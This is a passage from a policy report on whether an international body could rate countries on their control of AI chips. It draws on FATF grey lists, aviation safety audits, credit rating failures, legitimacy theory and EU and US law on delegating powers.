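Tailored assessments would address the complaint about Fiji more directly than the extra weight on results. A country that cannot afford investigators might do worse under a test of results than under a test of laws, and lose capital for longer. It is too early to know how this will work out, because the members adopted the first reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. If the recent gap of 17 to 20 months between report and listing holds, the new evaluations will not put any country on the grey list before about March 2027. None of the studies of listing effects covers the new system.

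### What would carry over to computing power

A list of countries that are risky places for AI chips would probably also lead companies to do more than the rules require. Chip sellers, like banks, face penalties if they supply the wrong customer, and Nvidia was quick to halt shipments to Malaysia. But de-risking, or dropping customers to avoid risk, depends on how the cost of a check compares with the profit from a deal. If a thorough check costs $50,000, a bank would close a correspondent account that earns it $30,000 a year. The same check adds only 0.05 per cent to the cost of a $100 million chip order. A chip seller would therefore probably question a large data centre, but might not reply to a university that wants a dozen chips.

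The lasting damage could be worse for computing power than for banking. A bank can reopen an account within months, but if the European cloud company chose the Philippines because Malaysia was on a list, its data centre would stay there for decades, even if Malaysia left the list the next year. The immediate damage would be smaller, though, because installed chips keep running, whereas a payment that a bank refuses fails that day. The 40 to 70 per cent recovery in capital flows is therefore not a forecast of how data centre investment would recover.

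The pressure for new laws depends on features of banking that data centres may not share. Nearly every country has banks, and those banks usually need their foreign partners much more than they need criminal customers. Data-centre operators in South-east Asia that rely on Chinese customers, however, might lobby against stricter controls. Countries that have no data centres yet would have no operators to lobby either way.

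FATF's use of action plans does not depend on banking. A chip list could give Indonesia five tasks, a deadline and a final inspection, and investors might then treat the listing as a sign of progress, as they may have done with the grey list since 2016. The tasks would need to require results, because Indonesia could otherwise complete them by passing a law that nobody enforces.

Researchers would have a better chance of finding out whether a chip list works than whether a money-laundering list does, because servers are easier to count than laundered money. A rating body would have to arrange for inspectors to count servers before it published its first list, so that researchers had a baseline for later counts.

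## Who could issue the ratings

Ratings would require an organization to employ the inspectors who count servers. In the fullest proposal for such a body, Trager and colleagues (2023) called for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. The proposal covers civilian AI and excludes systems that states build for their militaries and intelligence agencies. A certificate amounts to a rating with two classes, so it could distinguish Malaysia from the Philippines only if one passed and the other failed.

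### What a state would need for a certificate

The IAIO would check whether a state had written the international standards into its law and whether it could enforce them. The proposal sketches a standard with three licences. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10<sup>24</sup>. AI companies that train with a lot of compute would need the second, which would depend on their security and their record. The third would cover data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

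If Malaysia joined, the European cloud company's data centre in Johor would need a Malaysian licence. The company would have to account for every advanced chip it bought, protect the models on its servers, refuse computing power to unlicensed AI companies and report customers who trained the largest models. The IAIO would judge whether Malaysia's regulator enforced these requirements. A government that wanted a certificate would therefore know which laws to write.

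The example numbers are out of date. A cluster at the American rental threshold could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 39 days, so the licence would now cover many small developers. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the figure.

Another condition is harder to fix because it requires regulators to have the technical ability to check that a developer trained its model on the hardware it declared. According to Ansari, the chip meters that could help are not ready yet. If the IAIO applied its condition literally in 2026, it probably could not certify anyone. If it relaxed the condition, its certificates would rely on companies' self-reported figures.

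### Trade as the penalty

Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips to those states. A certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for importing chips, so Malaysia could earn one and still remain on the American list.

The import bar would work best for AI services that a foreign company sells directly, and much less well for ordinary goods. If a Thai factory designs a car part with a model from an uncertified state, the part looks the same as any other, so a customs officer would have to rely on the importer's account of how the factory designed it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. Controls on chips would be more effective, because few companies make them.

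Members might also have to enforce these bars to keep their own certificates. Suppose there are ten members, and each bar costs the country that imposes it $1 billion a year in lost trade but reduces risk by an amount worth $0.3 billion to every member. If all ten enforce, each is $2 billion better off. But each member is tempted to stop, because it would save $1 billion and lose only $0.3 billion. If a member that stopped also lost its certificate, and with it $5 billion of trade with the other nine, it would be worse off than if it had kept enforcing.

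The same arithmetic can also lead countries to leave. If one large market accounts for $4.5 billion of that $5 billion and leaves, the others must either bar its AI goods or leave too, which would cost them only the remaining $0.5 billion. Trager and colleagues warn that a few key markets could set off such a cascade by leaving. The United States and China are the obvious examples of key markets, and a regime that needs both to stay gives each of them a veto.

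### Seats and secrets

The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, a partnership of governments and companies, or an independent non-profit organisation. Trager and colleagues doubt that the UN is the right home, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Their summary of the regime describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit. The IAIO would need no treaty, because each member's trade law would give its certificates their force.

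The board would include states with leading AI industries, other states, technical experts and civil society groups. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and reserves board seats for the ten countries that the previous board judged most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats could go to different countries as others catch up. Reserving seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also put the states with the most to lose from a strict standard in charge of writing it.

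Countries without the staff to inspect AI companies could ask the IAIO to do it for them, while their own courts and ministries imposed the penalties. This answers the complaint that a binding rating punishes poor governments for being poor. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the IAIO would be certifying a country's oversight after carrying out much of it. Certifying such countries would cost less, as Trager and colleagues suggest it might, but partly because no separate body would check the IAIO's inspections.

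The rest of the design is meant to protect trade secrets. An inspector who tests a leading model might learn how its developer trained it, and a hacker might steal the inspector's files. National regulators would therefore inspect companies in their own countries, and the IAIO would see only what the regulators passed on. For standards that depend on secret knowledge, the proposal borrows from the IAEA's handling of intelligence reports, using non-disclosure agreements, a few cleared staff and private briefings for the director general. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it.

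Neither the United States nor China would be likely to take part without these safeguards. But with them, the countries with the most powerful AI would be checked the least directly. If Washington recommended a limit on some training method and kept its reasons secret, Beijing would very likely assume that the limit was meant to slow China down.

### Audits in aviation and shipping

The proposal draws on bodies that already assess states, including the Financial Action Task Force. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports and publishes the state's level of compliance. An audit can identify a "significant safety concern", meaning the state may be unable to oversee its aviation properly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits states on shipping in a similar way.

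Neither agency can punish anyone. Article 38 of the convention that created ICAO only requires a state that departs from a standard to notify the organisation. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that this rule has made compliance a habit because other states can see who is falling short, but concludes that such organisations "can recommend but cannot compel". Other governments enforce the standards. Their ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short of IMO standards, and several large markets refuse airlines from countries whose oversight does not meet ICAO's.

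Trager and colleagues point to the fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But jet engines, radar and better pilot training would have reduced accidents under any system, so the figures cannot show how much the audits contributed.

### Mexico's two years in Category 2

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself rates foreign aviation regulators, not individual airlines. Category 1 means a country's regulator meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 means it does not. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a single listed deficiency, such as missing laws, can put a country in Category 2, even if its regulator does well elsewhere.

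On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating to Category 2, over the Mexican government's objections. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, so Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). Aeromexico could still sell seats on Delta's flights.

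Aeromexico might have been run well, but it lost the chance to expand because its regulator had failed, while American airlines could go on flying to Mexico. A rating that one government issues can easily help that government's own companies, even if nobody intends it to. In this case Delta also lost something, which makes a protectionist motive less likely.

The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times over the next two years and restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA therefore both advised and examined Mexico. This seems better than leaving a country without help, but it gives the examiner a reason to judge its own advice a success.

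Mexico is being assessed again. The inspectors checked 339 items in August 2026 and raised 21 observations, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*. They will return in December to see what the regulator has fixed, and will give their result in February 2027. Mexico keeps Category 1 in the meantime.

India's case shows that an international clearance does not bind the United States, so a country that satisfies one assessor may still have to satisfy another. ICAO auditors raised two significant safety concerns in December 2012 and accepted in August 2013 that India had resolved them, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The FAA started its own audit the next month and downgraded India in January 2014. Indian government records later listed a shortage of flight operations inspectors as the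 main finding, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

The FAA's ratings do not seem to follow foreign policy closely. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (April 2025) puts China, Malaysia and the Philippines in Category 1, and Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states in Category 2. This is decent evidence that a government can rate a rival fairly when it has written criteria and both sides want safe flights. It is weaker evidence for AI, because the United States wants to keep advanced chips away from China however good Chinese regulators are.

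Enforcement is also easy in aviation because a plane has to land at an airport, where officials can see whose it is. A foreign AI service can reach users without passing any inspector, and the chips that run it may be in a third country.

### Rival designs since 2023

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency closer to the nuclear model. It would monitor projects, meaning companies and large data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself. A separate treaty would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield treats the difference from the IAIO as a matter of degree. The difference would matter quite a lot to the European cloud company, since an agency that inspected the Johor site could find it compliant whatever it thought of Malaysia's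 regulator.

Belfield argues that withholding chips would be effective because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years, so countries need continuing access and can't rely on stockpiles. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps, all in the United States or allied countries. However, Belfield expects resentment from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia, which might see the treaty as unfair, just as critics see the nuclear treaty. Belfield also expects that American allies would probably found the agency without China.

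Inspections would also take a long time to set up. The IAEA did not agree on standard terms for its inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would also want to protect their trade secrets, and they would have more money to spend on lobbying.

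*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports two common criticisms of an IAEA for AI: that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, and that AI develops faster than international institutions can respond. Several proposals it reviews would combine functions from different bodies instead of founding a new one. That would suit a country rating, because testing a model and judging a customs service take very different skills.

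Governments have moved towards a new institution but have not settled what it would do. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement asking UN members to explore creating a body that could set standards and enable verification. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed the statement, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Singapore's prime minister signed it two months before BIS listed the country. In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards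 within a year* (2026). The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December.

The signatories asked for independent evaluation of models and for common standards, but none of this amounts to a mandate to rate countries. A government can support such evaluation and standards without agreeing to let outsiders rate its regulators.

China is building a different kind of organisation, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's leader also backed the Nordic statement, so countries do not have to pick one side.

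Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to stress rights and safety, while WAICO plans to admit any sovereign state. The scores are rough because the researchers judged WAICO by its founding statements and some of the others by finished laws.

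A club that admits only like-minded states can rate outsiders harshly, because they have no vote. An organisation open to any sovereign state would find it awkward to rate a member's regulators as inadequate. If both kinds of body issued ratings, Malaysia might pass one and fail the other, and chip sellers would probably follow whichever rating the exporting countries had adopted.

### How earlier raters failed

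Credit rating agencies are the most important precedent for a binding rating by a private company. The large agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies whose debt they rated, which gave them a reason to please those companies. American regulators meanwhile wrote the ratings into law, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a good rating became valuable even to someone who did not believe it.

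Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top grade in 2006, according to the American commission that investigated the financial crisis. Rival agencies competed for the same fees, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could ask another. If several accredited bodies could rate countries for AI, and a good rating gave access to billions of dollars' worth of chips, governments would have the same incentive to shop around.

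In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required American federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. To measure the risk of lending to foreign governments, bank regulators replaced them with the OECD's export credit classes, which are also issued by an outside body. Outside the United States, many banks still use credit ratings to calculate their capital, though international rules now expect them to make their own checks as well.

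An agency's home country can bias its ratings, as payment can. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) compared the ratings that nine agencies from six countries gave to governments. Most of the differences between countries reflected their economies. But agencies tended to rate their own country better than its economic and political condition would predict, and also favoured countries with close economic or cultural ties to it. The bias grew after the financial crisis began. An American or Chinese company that rated countries for AI would probably have a similar bias, and its critics would assume that the bias was much larger than it was.

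Public ownership does not solve the problem. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The ranking had no legal force, but governments competed to climb it, and some paid the Bank for advice. In 2020 the Bank found that staff had altered data on China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in two editions. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but should have ranked 85th. Investigators hired by the Bank linked the change in China's ranking to pressure from the Bank's senior leadership, when the Bank wanted members' support for an increase in its capital. Some of those leaders disputed the findings. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

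Seven places in a ranking did not directly affect anyone's trade, yet the pressure was enough to corrupt the data. A binding AI rating would matter far more to a government. The Bank's case also suggests publishing the raw data, which makes quiet changes easier to spot. The report's replacement, *Business Ready*, publishes its data and has no single overall ranking.

### Four kinds of rater

A treaty body, a club of states, a private firm and a non-profit organisation would each have different strengths. The table rates how suited each is to assessing how well countries control advanced chips and AI.

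| Rater | Expertise | Access | Independence | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body, such as ICAO | Borrows specialists from members | Members agree to audits in advance | Exposed to pressure from large members | Members' dues |
| Club of states | Strong if the chip-making countries join | Good among members, poor elsewhere | Weak, since members use the ratings | Members |
| Private firm | Can hire quickly | Public documents and whatever clients provide | Depends on who pays | Fees or contracts |
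| Non-profit | Varies, often with a small staff | By invitation | Good if no single donor dominates | Fees, grants or both |

Access probably matters most for chips. A rater needs shipping records, delivery lists and the right to enter data centres, and a private firm or non-profit can get none of these without a government's help. A club of exporting countries could require its own chip sellers to hand over delivery records from the day it was founded. It could not force Malaysia to let inspectors into a data centre, but it could refuse a good rating until Malaysia did. The club's weakness is independence, because it would be a second-party assessor, like BIS.

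The case for a non-profit is stronger when the rating is about how a government treats its citizens. Much of the evidence comes from court records, journalists and victims, and a delegation of officials is unlikely to meet the victims. A non-profit could collect this evidence without the government's permission. It could also more easily publish an unwelcome conclusion about a country that exporting states want as an ally.

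Any rater would face a shortage of experts. Trager and colleagues note that a small number of private companies employ most of the people who could write technical standards. A rater would have to borrow them or outbid their employers, and borrowed experts would return to companies with an interest in the ratings. The shortage is less of a problem for country ratings than for model testing, because lawyers and former customs officers can do much of the work.

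The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit that sets standards for responsible forestry, offers a way to limit capture. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers with equal power, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. An AI body could give chambers to exporting states, importing states and civil society. But two chambers might then block a standard the third needed, and Trager and colleagues warn that too much conflict inside a body would paralyse it.

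Funding could come from a levy on chip sales. A charge of 0.05 per cent would raise $50 million for every $100 billion of chips sold, and no country would pay for its own rating. But the body would lose income whenever a bad rating stopped a sale. Members could avoid this by fixing the budget for several years and returning any surplus. Advice to governments should come from a separate organisation, or at least a separate budget, given what happened at the World Bank.

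Several bodies could also share the work, as they do in aviation. A treaty body could write the standard, a non-profit could assess countries, and exporting states could decide what each class means for trade. India's experience suggests that exporting states would sometimes overrule the assessor, so a binding rating would need a rule for when they may do so.

### Who would accredit the assessor

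Companies already face assessors that are themselves checked by another body. More than forty organisations certify forests and timber companies under FSC standards, and one body, Assurance Services International, accredits all of them. For AI, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Other standards in the same family cover bodies that test products, inspect installations or certify management systems.

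None of these standards covers how to judge a state. An accredited certifier could usefully examine whether a customs service follows its own written procedures, but that would not show a chip seller whether the courts punish smugglers or whether a minister can order the customs service to ignore smuggling. The closest practice is probably in human rights. A global alliance of national human rights institutions has a committee of its own members that grades each country's institution A or B, mainly on its independence from the government. The grade covers only that institution, not the whole state, and is given by its peers.

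ICAO, IMO and the FAA rate states without being accredited themselves. Governments accept their findings because of their technical reputations and, in the FAA's case, the size of the US market. A new body rating countries for AI would start without a reputation, so it would need accreditation more than these three do.

National accreditation bodies, which accredit ordinary assessors, check one another and have no final authority above them. They follow a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and send teams to evaluate one another. Those that pass accept each other's work. This works because the bodies have little reason to judge each other too harshly or too generously. It would work less well for bodies that rate states, because their own governments would be among those rated.

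A panel from several existing organisations might do better. Aviation auditors, money-laundering assessors and customs specialists could check whether an AI rater had followed its method, and they would have no stake in the chip trade. They could also have two teams rate the same countries independently. Suppose each team puts 10 of 20 countries in the bad class, and the teams agree on the class of 14. Chance would produce about 10 agreements, so the teams reached only 4 of the 10 possible beyond chance. Ratings that depend so heavily on which team made them should not be binding.

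Two teams that rely on the same flawed trade statistics would make the same mistake, so agreement alone would not prove that the teams were right. The panel would have to compare past ratings with what inspectors later found in data centres, including some in well-rated countries. That requires a few years of ratings without legal force, during which governments could learn how often a rater was wrong.

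## Whether an outside body may rate states

Even a rater with a good record would need to explain why Malaysia should accept its decisions. The argument for giving its ratings binding force makes five claims:

1. AI risks differ enough between countries for a whole-country class to be useful.
2. An outside body can judge those differences better than governments or companies can.
3. The body has authority over the states it rates, or can earn it.
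4. Its ratings can lawfully bind the companies and officials who use them.
5. The burdens fall fairly.

If all five claims are true, governments may require companies to follow the ratings. An advisory rating seems to need only claims 1 and 2, because nobody has to obey it. But banks treat FATF's grey list almost as an order, so a body that issues an influential advisory rating would owe the rated states some justification too.

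### Whether countries differ enough

The best objection to claim 1 is that most of the variation in risk is within countries, and that checks on sites and customers capture it. In the earlier example, a site that passes the screen has a 1.9 per cent chance of diverting chips if it is in country A, the riskier country, and 0.2 per cent if it is in country B. The country still matters, but a chip seller would have to fear diversion a great deal to refuse a site that is 98 per cent likely not to divert chips.

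The reply is that site checks cannot remove risks from the state itself, such as seizure of model weights or misuse by the police. Claim 1 is therefore fairly safe for placing weights and selling to governments. For chips, it holds mainly where nobody can check the sites.

### Who is the better judge

An outside body would probably know less than the people it replaced. Governments have intelligence reports, and cloud companies have customer records. BIS may know of smuggling routes that it cannot publish without exposing an informant.

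However, the governments and companies that know more than an outside body also have interests of their own. BIS counted a military partnership in the Emirates' favour, and a cloud company earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen. A trusted outside body might also collect records that rival chip sellers would not show each other, and so notice a buyer who orders a little from each.

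That supports claim 2 as far as measurement goes. Deciding how much risk to accept is a different kind of judgement, and inspectors have no special insight into it. Suppose the body finds that 3 per cent of the chips delivered to a country go missing. The exporting states bear most of the danger from the lost chips, while the importing country would be hurt most by a ban, so they will disagree about whether 3 per cent is too much. Elected governments could set the cut-off and leave the measuring to the body, although the choice of weights can affect a country's class as much as the cut-off does.

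### Consent, procedure and results

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish between an institution that people believe has the right to rule and one that actually has it. Ruling includes making rules and penalizing those who break them, so a rating body could rule without police or courts. If it is legitimate, those subject to its rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular decision. A club member who agreed to the rules has such a reason to follow one that seems silly. Malaysia's ministers would need a similar reason to accept a bad rating they thought was mistaken.

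One possible source of a rating body's authority is the consent of states, which could sign a treaty, send delegates and vote on the standards. But many governments do not represent their people, so their signatures carry little moral weight, and Buchanan and Keohane add that a weak democracy's participation is "hardly voluntary" if staying out would be very costly. A country that joined a rating body to keep its chip supply would be in that position. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical study of their theory, describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and what the consent of states can justify.

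An exporting state could reply that it doesn't need the buyer's consent, because nobody has a right to American chips and a rating binds only the sellers. This serious argument would settle the matter if states had no trade obligations, but most trading states have promised not to discriminate between one another, and the rated country's companies have invested in reliance on those promises. A state that can do great damage by refusing to sell probably owes an explanation, even if it has no duty to sell.

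Fair procedure could also give the rating body authority. A government that has seen the criteria, answered the evidence and had an appeal has some reason to accept an unfavorable rating, much as the loser of a fair trial does. But a fair hearing does not justify a bad standard, and rich states can send more lawyers to the hearing.

If its ratings reduced smuggling or abuse, that might also justify the body. But a new body has no results yet, and nobody has shown that public listings reduce money laundering, even after two decades of them. A rating that cut diversion by half could still be unjust if the poorest countries lost their access to computing power.

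Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements for legitimacy arise from the communities that must accept an institution's authority and from wider social norms. Exporting states would probably judge a rating body mainly by its results, rated states by how much say they had in its decisions, and campaigners by what happened to people living under bad governments. A body that satisfied only the exporters could still enforce its ratings, so the other communities would distrust it.

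### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane combine these ideas in what they call the Complex Standard. It includes the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, which creates a presumption of legitimacy but doesn't guarantee it. It also includes three conditions on what the institution does and a set of requirements about information. They set the standard lower than full justice because if everybody had to find an institution just, it would never win enough support to achieve anything.

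A body founded by the chip-exporting states would have the consent of many democracies, but perhaps not of the countries it was most likely to rate poorly, which could include democracies such as Brazil and Indonesia. Buchanan and Keohane worry about this because democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners.

Minimal moral acceptability, one of the three conditions, requires that the institution not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Ratings of data centres will rarely threaten anyone's subsistence. But a body would fail this condition if its ratings harmed a group the way the minerals boycott harmed families in Congo, and it carried on after learning of the harm.

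Comparative benefit is the hardest condition for a country rating to meet. The institution must provide something that no feasible alternative could provide much better. In the worked example, site-by-site screening in both countries stopped nine-tenths as many diverters as a ban on country A and blocked only about a fifth as many clean sites. If governments could run such a screen, a body whose ratings worked as bans would probably fail the condition, but one that sent inspectors to the riskier country might pass. A rating body would compare better with the present arrangement, in which one government names five countries and publishes no measurements.

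Institutional integrity means that the body's conduct matches its own goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed enforcement in the 1990s for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A rating body that upgraded a country in the month that country signed a defence pact would invite the same accusation of favouritism.

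Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to publish the information that critics need. They compare an institution that refuses to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Outsiders must also be able to use the information to check the body's work and to argue about its goals and whom it should answer to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Some capable outside critics already track AI chip smuggling, including Epoch AI and C4ADS, which publish their own estimates. Secret evidence is the main obstacle, because outsiders could not test a rating based on intercepted messages.

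Philosophers call these conditions counting principles: the more of them an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves no fixed threshold for legitimacy. The United States could judge a rating body legitimate because the alternative was uncontrolled smuggling, while Malaysia, considering the same features, judged it illegitimate.

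### Global administrative law

Lawyers have approached the problem through the rules that restrain officials at home. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argue that much of what international bodies do is administration, because it consists of making specific decisions and detailed rules rather than negotiating treaties. They describe a growing body of practice that holds such bodies to standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and provides effective review of their decisions. No single court enforces these standards as a code, and many international lawyers still think that administration belongs almost entirely to states.

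Their definition is broad enough to cover any body that might rate countries for AI. It includes formal organisations, informal networks of regulators, and private bodies whose work has particular public significance, so a non-profit rater would not be exempt merely because it is not a government. They cite FATF as a body that assesses particular states' policies and penalises violations. The table applies their five requirements to three existing lists.

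| Requirement | American chip list | FATF grey list | EU deforestation classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Names and a summary, no measurements | Grades, thresholds and each country's tasks | Method, thresholds and data sources |
| Participation | Public comments after the rule took effect | Members discuss each report; non-members have no vote | Formal consultation for borderline countries only |
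| Reasons | One general finding for five countries | Outstanding faults, country by country | Anyone can work them out from the figures |
| Legality | Based on a 2018 law, but lawyers doubt some of the powers | No legal force of its own | Based on a regulation; the European Parliament says the Commission went too far |
| Review | Little prospect in court | No appeal to an outside body | EU courts |

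FATF's list does well on giving reasons but badly on allowing review, although it has done more measurable damage to economies than the other two. Part of the explanation is that FATF only "encourages" banks to consider the list, which is not a decision that a court would normally review. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) describes a similar gap in EU law, where agencies issue guidelines that are formally optional but hard for companies to ignore. EU judges have partly closed that gap. In 2021 the Court of Justice reviewed the validity of banking guidelines after a French court referred a case to it, even though the guidelines were not binding and no one could have sued to annul them directly.

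### Delegation in European law

A 1958 European judgment poses a problem for Claim 4. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let outside bodies run a financial scheme for the supply of scrap metal, and the steel company Meroni challenged it. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which it must supervise and courts must be able to review. It may not delegate discretion so wide that using it amounts to making economic policy. In Romano (1981), the court added that an administrative commission could not adopt acts with the force of law.

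Simoncini argues that practice and later judgments have weakened these limits. In 2014 Britain lost a challenge to the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) that the power was lawful because conditions and criteria limited the regulator's discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) interprets the ruling as confirming much of the EU's existing use of specialised agencies.

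That may be weaker support for an international AI rater, because the securities regulator is an EU body and the rater would not be. A legal note, *Assessment ECJ Case C-270/12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), points out that the bodies in Meroni were external, that the High Authority did not control how they used their powers, and that the court had no jurisdiction over what they did. A rater in Geneva whose classes automatically took effect in Europe would be much more like those bodies than the securities regulator is.

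The EU could instead let the rater recommend a class and have the Commission adopt it. The rulings on Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in June 2017, suggest how closely the Commission would have to examine the recommendation. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, decided to sell the bank to a competitor for one euro, and the Commission approved the decision in less than an hour. Investors complained that the Commission had rubber-stamped it. In 2022 the EU's General Court held that the Commission's informal involvement beforehand was enough and that it could refer to the agency's reasons instead of giving its own. Simoncini reports the criticism that such a reference does not show whether the Commission used its own judgement.

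On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the technical and discretionary aspects of the decision were "inextricably linked", so investors could not challenge the agency's scheme separately from the Commission's endorsement of it. If a country rating worked the same way, Malaysia would have to sue the Commission rather than the rater. The ruling also weakens the case for having inspectors measure and politicians set the cut-off, since the judges did not think the two could be separated in a bank rescue.

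European courts have refused to accept an outside list on trust. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had no chance to defend himself. Kadi was an individual, and a state could not claim all of his rights. But companies that lost their chips because of an outside rating would have a good argument that EU courts must examine the basis for that rating.

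### Delegation in American law

American courts place a similar limit on private bodies. In *Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors, calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later the court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. An AI rating body with American cloud companies on its board would risk repeating the flaw in the 1936 law, since those companies compete with the operators in Johor.

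The current U.S. rule comes from the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' expected revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the figures to set what each must pay. A campaign group argued that the FCC approved the estimates so routinely that the non-profit was really in charge. The court rejected this argument by six votes to three because the private body's recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

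BIS could probably let a non-profit rate countries and then adopt the ratings, even if BIS nearly always agreed with them. But the court also relied on the FCC's control over the company, whose directors it appoints and whose budget it approves, and a rater that BIS controlled in this way would no longer be a third party. If the rater were independent, BIS could instead cite the coal case of 1940, where the boards consisted of producers and the decisive fact was the commission's power to refuse their proposals. No court has applied that reasoning to an international rater of countries, though, so a careful government lawyer would want Congress to authorise the arrangement.

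Giving the rater enforcement powers would be riskier. Congress created a private authority to police doping and safety in horse racing, with powers to investigate, impose fines and go to court. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in June 2026 that the authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional because it can use them without asking the Federal Trade Commission, its supervising agency. The Sixth Circuit had ruled the opposite way in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the two courts disagreed about whether review after a penalty is enough. The Fifth Circuit objected that penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the commission suspends them, and that an accused stable might settle just to end the trouble. By early September, both sides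 had asked the Supreme Court to take the dispute.

A rating that cut off chips on the day of publication, with an appeal afterwards, would share that defect. American courts could also resist a rating from a treaty body. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions governments had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not American law. The judges said that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking to an international body.

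Claim 4 is therefore safest on both sides of the Atlantic if a public authority adopts each rating and is free to reject it. However, a government can use this freedom to protect its allies. Requiring it to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the rater's class could limit this, because anyone could then count how often its allies benefited.

### Trade law

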